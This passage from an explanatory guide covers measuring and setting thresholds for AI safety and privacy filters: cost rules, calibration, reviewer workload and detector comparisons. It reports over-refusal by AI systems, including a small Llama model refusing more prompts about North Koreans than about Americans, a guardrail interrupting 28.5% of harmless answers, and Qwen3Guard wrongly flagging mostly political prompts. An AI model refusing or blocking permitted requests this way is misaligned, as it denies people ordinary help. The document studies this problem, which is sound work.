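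Another version of the filter sent some referrals to a language model, which could turn them into blocks. Blocks rose from 51 to 1,543, and the share of harmless texts blocked without human review rose from 1.51% to 4.73%. With referrals counted as detections, both versions had the same precision, recall and false positive rate. A report should therefore state how many items were allowed, how many were referred and how many were blocked.

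### Categories and user groups

Differences between user groups can disappear from the data before anyone calculates a rate. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) asked a small Llama model how it would feel about living or working with people described as American or North Korean. The model refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Researchers who measure bias often discard refusals before scoring the answers, which removes this difference from the results. A company would make the same mistake if it judged its assistant only on the responses its filter let through. In a second set of prompts, a search that recognised only one style of apostrophe missed 20 refusals containing "can't", which lowered the ratio between the groups from 1.76 to 1.15.

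### An example report

Anthropic's refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05% were hard to compare because they differed in unit, coverage and traffic. The report below gives those details for the shop's filter. All the report's figures are invented, and ranges in brackets are 95% intervals unless noted otherwise.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One response from the assistant |
| Traffic and dates | All 1,000,000 live responses, 1–30 November 2026 |
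| Filter | Same version all month, flags scores above 0.9 |
| Label definition | A complete card number or access token that belongs to a real account. Test numbers and invented numbers don't count. |
| Labelling | Two reviewers, without access to scores. They disagreed on 12 of 200 flags, and a third reviewer decided. |
| Base rate | About 290 per million, from correct flags plus estimated misses (200 to 1,900, adding the ends of the separate intervals) |
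| Flag rate | 1,000 flags, or 0.10% |
| Precision | 40 of 200 random flags, or 20% (15–26%) |
| Recall on real traffic | 69%, from 3,000 unflagged responses in two score bands (8–84%, combining the ends of the separate intervals) |
| Recall on planted targets | 380 of 400, or 95% (92–97%), probably too high because the items came from templates |
| Precision by category | Card numbers: 18 of 150, or 12% (8–18%). Access tokens: 22 of 50, or 44% (31–58%). |
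| Precision by user group | Shoppers: 12 of 80, or 15% (9–24%). Sellers: 28 of 120, or 23% (17–32%). |
| Wrong flags per 100,000 responses | Shoppers: 38. Sellers: 460. |
| Action taken | Masked the number in 750 responses, blocked 250 responses with suspected tokens, referred none |

The two recall figures are far apart, and a vendor would be tempted to report only the 95%. The rows on user groups also need to be read together. Precision is higher for sellers than for shoppers, but sellers get about twelve times as many wrong flags per response because the filter flags their responses far more often.

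## Where should the threshold be set between false flags and misses?

The filter in the example report flags every response that scores above 0.9. A lower threshold would catch more card numbers and access tokens but also produce more false flags. The best setting depends on how much harm a false flag does compared with a miss.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a response contains a card number. A flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false flag. Letting the response through has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

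p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false flag, the threshold is 1 / 51, or about 2%. The shop should then flag a response even if it is 97% likely to be harmless. The 2% applies to each response separately, and the filter's precision would be higher because most flagged responses would be well above the threshold.

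The formula assumes that a correct flag costs nothing, which is untrue if somebody has to read every flag. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost model that fits this case. Every flag costs C, right or wrong, and every miss costs L, so the threshold is C / L. If L is 50 times C, the threshold is again 2%.

The consequences of an error can also differ from item to item. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. A bank that approves the payment loses the whole amount if it was fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it was legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. An output filter could likewise use a lower threshold for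 a token that gives access to the customer database than for one that gives access to a test server.

By the same rule, anyone who flags only above a probability of 90% is treating a false flag as nine times as bad as a miss. Few businesses would say that about card numbers, but a score of 0.9 rarely means a probability of 90%, so a score threshold of 0.9 doesn't necessarily imply that judgment.

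### Scores that aren't probabilities

*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank items correctly. In the audit behind the shop's report, only 20% of the responses that scored above 0.9 contained a target, and only 1% of those between 0.5 and 0.9 did, so the scores ranked the two groups correctly but weren't calibrated.

If a miss is as bad as 50 false flags, the shop should flag a band only when more than about 2% of its items are targets. The measured share is 20% in the higher band and 1% in the lower, so the shop should flag only the higher band. Flagging the lower band as well would catch about 90 more targets, equivalent to avoiding 4,500 false flags, but would add 8,910 false flags. The 1% estimate comes from a sample of 1,000, and its 95% interval of 0.5% to 1.8% is also below 2%. If the shop had applied the 2%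 threshold directly to the raw scores, it would have flagged both bands and probably much more.

Training data often causes this mismatch. Suppose half of a classifier's training examples were targets and its scores are correct for that mix. In traffic where 1 response in 1,000 contains a target, the odds conversion used for published precision turns a score of 0.9 into a probability of only 0.9%. A 2% threshold on this traffic corresponds to a score of about 0.95, so a company whose threshold looks strict may consider misses far worse than false flags.

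Safety classifiers also tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the average gap between models' confidence and their accuracy exceeded 10 percentage points even for two of the better models. *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) still found unreliable confidence scores in Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, although both were among the strongest classifiers it tested. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, had the smallest average gap, at about 9 points.

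Some classifiers give operators almost no choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a safety model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of the model's scores were practically 0 or 1. When the researchers limited its false positive rate to 1%, its recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

### Comparing thresholds by total cost

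A company with labelled traffic can skip the probabilities and add up the cost of the mistakes at each threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives the formula:

expected cost per item = (misses / items) × C_FN + (false flags / items) × C_FP

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, how likely each of several thousand emails was to be phishing. The model gave only 11 different values, such as 0.85 and 0.9, so a small change in the threshold often has no effect, while a slightly larger one changes whether many emails are flagged. A threshold chosen on one set of emails to flag 1% of legitimate ones flagged 4% of the legitimate emails in the test.

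Their remedy ranks each new email against 2,000 emails known to be legitimate, and flags it only if almost none of them scored as high:

rank value = (1 + legitimate emails scoring at least as high) / (2,000 + 1)

Flagging values of 0.01 or less keeps the expected false positive rate at or below 1%, provided that new legitimate emails resemble the 2,000. In the test, it was 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 1% of emails are phishing, 10,000 emails produce these mistakes:

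| Threshold | False flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen on earlier emails | 396 | 6.2 |
| Chosen by rank | 79 | 12.5 |

The stricter threshold avoids about 50 false flags for each extra miss, so the two thresholds are equally good if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag. If 2% of emails were phishing, the stricter threshold would avoid only 25 false flags per extra miss, and the looser one would be better. Most of the "phishing" in the test was ordinary spam, though, which does much less harm when missed.

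The F1 score doesn't show how a threshold trades false flags against misses. On the test set, where about half the emails were phishing or spam, F1 was 0.949 for the looser threshold and 0.930 for the stricter one. If only 1% of emails were phishing, the same error rates would give 0.32 and 0.66, so the stricter threshold would score higher. Neither calculation accounts for the harm a miss causes.

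Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) showed in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, with calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. A classifier with a best F1 of 0.9 gets a threshold of 45%, as if a miss were 1.2 times as harmful as a false flag. One with a best F1 of 0.1 gets a threshold of 5%, as if a miss were 19 times as harmful. The implied harm of a miss therefore depends on the classifier's quality, although a leaked card number does the same harm in both cases. A classifier with no information maximises F1 by flagging everything.

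Measuring filters by plain accuracy treats a miss and a false flag as equally costly, which implies a threshold of 50%. Accuracy was still the most common measure at two of the three 2024 research conferences that Flores and colleagues surveyed. When the exact cost ratio is unknown, they recommend averaging the cost over a plausible range of ratios. If the shop believes that a miss costs between 20 and 100 times as much as a false flag, it should compare filters only at thresholds from about 1% to 5%.

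### A threshold for each action

The cost of a false flag depends on what the filter does next. Suppose the assistant drafts replies that a human agent sends, and a leaked card number costs the shop 100 units. The other figures below are also invented:

| Action | Cost if the reply is harmless | Harm prevented if it contains a card number | Best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Warn the agent | 1 | 50 | 2% |
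| Mask the number | 10 | 90 | 18% |
| Block the reply | 25 | 100 | 60% |

Each threshold comes from comparing an action with the next milder one. Masking does 9 units more harm than a warning when the reply is harmless and prevents 40 units more when it isn't, so the threshold is 9 / (9 + 40) = 18%. Blocking prevents only 10 units more than masking, perhaps because the rest of the reply includes the customer's name and expiry date. If masking prevented all the harm, blocking would never be worthwhile.

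Microsoft's *Create a custom sensitive information type using PowerShell* similarly advises Purview users to block at higher confidence and send notifications at lower confidence. Purview's confidence levels aren't probabilities, so a company still has to measure each level's precision to know whether blocking makes sense at that level.

Microsoft's ready-made policies use the number of matches instead. The Australian financial template described in *What the DLP policy templates include* sends a notification when a file shared outside the company contains one to nine matches. Ten or more trigger a block, which the employee can override by giving a business reason. A higher count makes it more likely that at least one match is real, and means a larger leak if they all are.

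Overrides make false blocks less disruptive, because an employee loses a minute instead of an afternoon. Microsoft's *Manage and respond to data loss prevention policy violations* suggests reading the reasons employees give for overrides to find rules that need adjusting. It also warns that a dishonest employee who knows about an exception could hide a deliberate leak among legitimate messages. Overrides suit employees who make honest mistakes, but a chatbot can't offer one to someone who wants instructions for a weapon.

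### What reviewers can check in a day

If people review the flags, their time sets another limit. Suppose a service produces a million responses a day, of which 100 contain card numbers, and its filter gives calibrated probabilities:

| Probability | Responses | Card numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 10% to 50% | 200 | 40 |
| 2% to 10% | 300 | 12 |
| Below 2% | 999,450 | 8 |

The 2% threshold would produce 550 flags a day, but the reviewers can check only 250. If they check flags in order of arrival, they will find about 42 leaked card numbers. Raising the threshold to 10% would reduce the flags to 250, so they could check every one and find 80, almost twice as many.

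Flores and colleagues distinguish a fixed quota like this from independent decisions, because reviewing one flag leaves less time for the others. The company can still use the cost rule to decide whether to hire. Checking the other 300 flags would find 12 more card numbers, or one per 25 reviews. If a miss costs as much as 50 reviews, hiring more reviewers would save money.

A small error in the false positive rate can overwhelm a team of analysts. Bista and colleagues describe a company with 50,000 emails a day, where a 1% rate sends about 500 legitimate emails to analysts and a 1.5% rate sends 750. But their system of graded actions starts analyst review at a rank value of 0.10, which allows up to 10% of legitimate emails to reach an analyst or a stricter step. At the same company, that would be nearly 5,000 emails a day.

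The review workload can also jump when the traffic changes. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold so that a safety classifier would decide at least 80% of cases itself and pass on the rest. On three new test sets, a version trained without the paper's calibration method decided only 34% to 42% of cases. A team that had planned to review 20% of cases would have had to review about three times as many.

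### Cisco's comparison at a fixed false positive rate

A company that can't quantify the harm of a miss can set a maximum false positive rate and measure the resulting recall. Hsu and Berlin compared four detectors of personal data this way in their October 2026 study. For each detector and each kind of identifier, they chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 WildChat conversations. They then measured recall on two other datasets, AI4Privacy and NVIDIA's Nemotron-PII.

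Their own detector is small, with 141 million parameters. They trained it on 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets, after GPT-5 Mini had relabelled every example according to written definitions. The table shows some of the results. The first number in each cell is recall under Hsu and Berlin's labels, and the second is recall under the collection's original labels:

| Collection and type | Cisco | OpenAI Privacy Filter | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 |
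|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy, cards | 0.976 / 0.955 | – | 0.685 / 0.573 | 0.568 / 0.416 |
| AI4Privacy, phones | 0.904 / 0.797 | 0.948 / 0.953 | 0.808 / 0.743 | 0.935 / 0.886 |
| AI4Privacy, passports | 0.967 / 0.740 | – | – | 0.825 / 0.197 |
| Nemotron, cards | 0.997 / 0.996 | – | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.975 / 0.974 |
| Nemotron, IP addresses | 0.986 / 0.999 | – | 0.721 / 0.995 | 0.652 / 0.922 |

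A dash means the detector had no matching category. Cisco's detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under its own labels and in 9 under the original labels. It also processed about 60 texts a second, compared with 6 to 31 for the others.

Relaxing the limit from 0.1% to 0.25% raised its card recall on AI4Privacy only slightly, from 0.976 to 0.985, and at 0.5% recall was 0.986. Fastino's detector gained much more, rising from 0.568 to 0.706 at 0.25% and 0.815 at 0.5%, so a strict limit hurts a weaker detector more.

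The value of the extra recall depends on the base rate. Raising the limit to 0.25% allows up to 150 more false flags per 100,000 conversations. If 10 of those conversations contained card numbers, Cisco's detector would find 0.09 more of them, or about 1,700 false flags for each extra card number. Phone numbers are in about 410 of every 100,000 WildChat conversations, and recall for them rose from 0.904 to 0.956. With that increase, the detector would find 21 more phone numbers, at about 7 false flags each. These figures assume that recall on chats would match recall on AI4Privacy, but they show that using one limit for every category means accepting very different numbers of false flags for each extra detection. A leaked card number usually does more harm than a leaked phone number, but few companies would consider it over 200 times as harmful.

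The limits also add up across the twelve categories, so the looser limit raises the worst-case share of conversations wrongly flagged from 1.2% to 3%. To keep the total at 0.1%, each category could have only about 8 false positives in the 100,000 conversations, too few to set a threshold precisely.

### How the labels shape the comparison

Recall for social security numbers on AI4Privacy was 69 percentage points lower with the original labels. In five of the collection's categories, Hsu and Berlin had removed between 59% and 86% of the labelled examples, mostly because they lacked context.

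To support this decision, they searched for words that name the identifier, such as "passport". These direct context words appeared in 54.2% of the examples that both sets of labels counted, but in only 0.24% of those they had removed. The gap is partly circular because their definition requires context, so GPT-5 Mini was bound to remove mostly examples without it. The result confirms that the labels follow the definition, but it doesn't show whether the definition suits a company's needs.

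An audit by two other language models gives more independent evidence. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 judged 50 removed examples from each of the five categories and agreed with 68% and 72% of the removals, respectively. One doubtful removal was "756.0754.6599.08", which has the format of a Swiss social security number.

The original labels may sometimes be more relevant for a filter that reads only the chatbot's reply. If a user asks for a passport number and the model replies with only the number, the reply is a leak even though it contains no context.

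Hsu and Berlin also used their own labels to count false positives on WildChat. If a rival detector flagged a bare card number, they counted that as a false positive, which would raise the detector's threshold and lower its recall. They partly checked for this by treating every flag as false and limiting the flag rate to 0.5%. Their detector then had the highest recall in 12 of 14 comparisons, down from all 14 when they used the labels to count false positives and applied the same limit, so the choice of labels explains little of its lead.

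Its advantage also holds for examples included in both sets of labels. Across card, social security and tax numbers, it found 98.9% of the German examples, while NVIDIA's detector found 61.5%. Both did worse in Telugu, at 65.4% and 50.6% respectively.

### Training on the natural mix

The mix of training examples can move the threshold without anyone choosing to. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, trained a classifier to find unsafe prompts written by Taiwanese users. One version learned from data with the natural share of unsafe prompts, about 7%, and another from a set that was half unsafe. They tested both on 665 prompts, of which 133 were unsafe:

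| Training data | Precision | Recall | False flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half unsafe | 0.962 | 0.962 | 5 | 5 |
| Natural share | 0.992 | 0.940 | 1 | 8 |

The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates. Training on the natural mix removed four false flags and added three misses, so the difference could easily be due to chance. At the natural rate of 7%, the same error rates would mean about four fewer false flags for each extra miss, which is worthwhile only if a miss does less than four times as much harm as a false flag.

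Elkan predicted the direction of this effect in 2001. By his theorem, cutting the harmless examples until they make up half of the data has the same effect as keeping the natural mix and lowering the threshold from 50% to about 7%. The balanced version therefore weights a miss roughly 13 times as heavily as a false flag. Elkan advised training on the natural mix and setting the threshold afterwards, which makes the relative weight of the two errors explicit.

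The natural mix may have other benefits, because the version trained on it had higher precision at most levels of recall. But Chu and colleagues trained that version on 16,267 examples and the balanced one on only 2,336, so the extra data could explain the higher precision. They also tested only prompts, and a filter on responses might behave differently.

### Irreversible harm and lost use

The best argument for a low threshold is that some harm can't be undone. Nobody can take back working instructions for a nerve agent, whereas a bank can replace a leaked card and a developer can revoke a leaked token.

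Taken far enough, this argument implies that the company shouldn't offer the product at all. Suppose a miss is a million times as bad as a false flag, which gives a threshold of one in a million, and 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful. Unless the filter catches more than about 90% of harmful exchanges, those it passes will still be harmful more often than one in a million, and the company should refuse them all. Anyone who assumes a miss does that much harm is probably ignoring the fact that most people who get a dangerous answer never act on it or could have found it elsewhere.

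False flags also do more harm than they seem to when people count them one at a time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* includes a classifier that checks answers sentence by sentence. At a low threshold, it stopped 95% of harmful answers early but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. If 1 answer in 1,000 were harmful, it would interrupt about 300 harmless answers for each harmful one it stopped. Ordinary answers are probably easier to clear than those in the test, but even a tenth of that rate would drive many users away.

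False positives may all concern the same subject. Chu and colleagues found that the strict setting of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of their 532 safe prompts, and 18 of the 21 were about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Someone who mainly asks about politics could not tell from the average false positive rate of 4% how often their own safe prompts would be flagged.

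Too many flags can also reduce recall, because reviewers stop paying attention. Suppose a filter flags 95% of leaks, but its reviewers are so used to false alarms that they dismiss 40% of the leaks it flags. The company would find 57% of its leaks. With a higher threshold, the filter might flag only 80% of leaks, but if reviewers dismissed only 10% of those, the company would find 72%.

Irreversible harm is therefore a better reason for a low threshold on a step that causes little disruption than on a block. A second classifier can check thousands of suspicious answers without users noticing, as in Anthropic's two-stage system, which then needs to refuse only the answers that still look dangerous. When a token is flagged as leaked, a company could automatically cancel it and issue a new one. If that takes the owner a minute, the company can accept many false flags for each real leak.
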